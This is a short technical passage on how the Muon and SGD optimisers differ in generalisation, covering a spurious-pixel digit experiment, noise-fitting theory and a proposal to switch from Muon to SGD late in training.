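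*To Use or not to Use Muon* gives the clearest evidence that which optimiser does better depends on the task. It added one pixel to each handwritten digit, at a position that gave away the answer, and later tested the network on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy on these digits than Muon, because it relied on the shape alone for longer. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better. The digits and the optimisers stayed the same, so the strength of the misleading feature must have caused the reversal.

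The claim that Muon harms generalisation by letting the network fit noise rests more on theory. Rahaman and colleagues showed that a network can fit the true labels before high-frequency noise, so stopping training early can keep it from fitting the noise. Learning strong and weak modes at the same speed should weaken this protection. *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest late in training, when the small singular values of the update may be mostly noise and Muon enlarges them.

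*Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima* proposes one remedy, switching from Muon to SGD with momentum once noise dominates the gradient. This would keep Muon's early gains on rare items and avoid the extra fluctuation later. The switch would probably not recover a shared solution that the network missed at the start, because by then the network would already fit the training data in another way.
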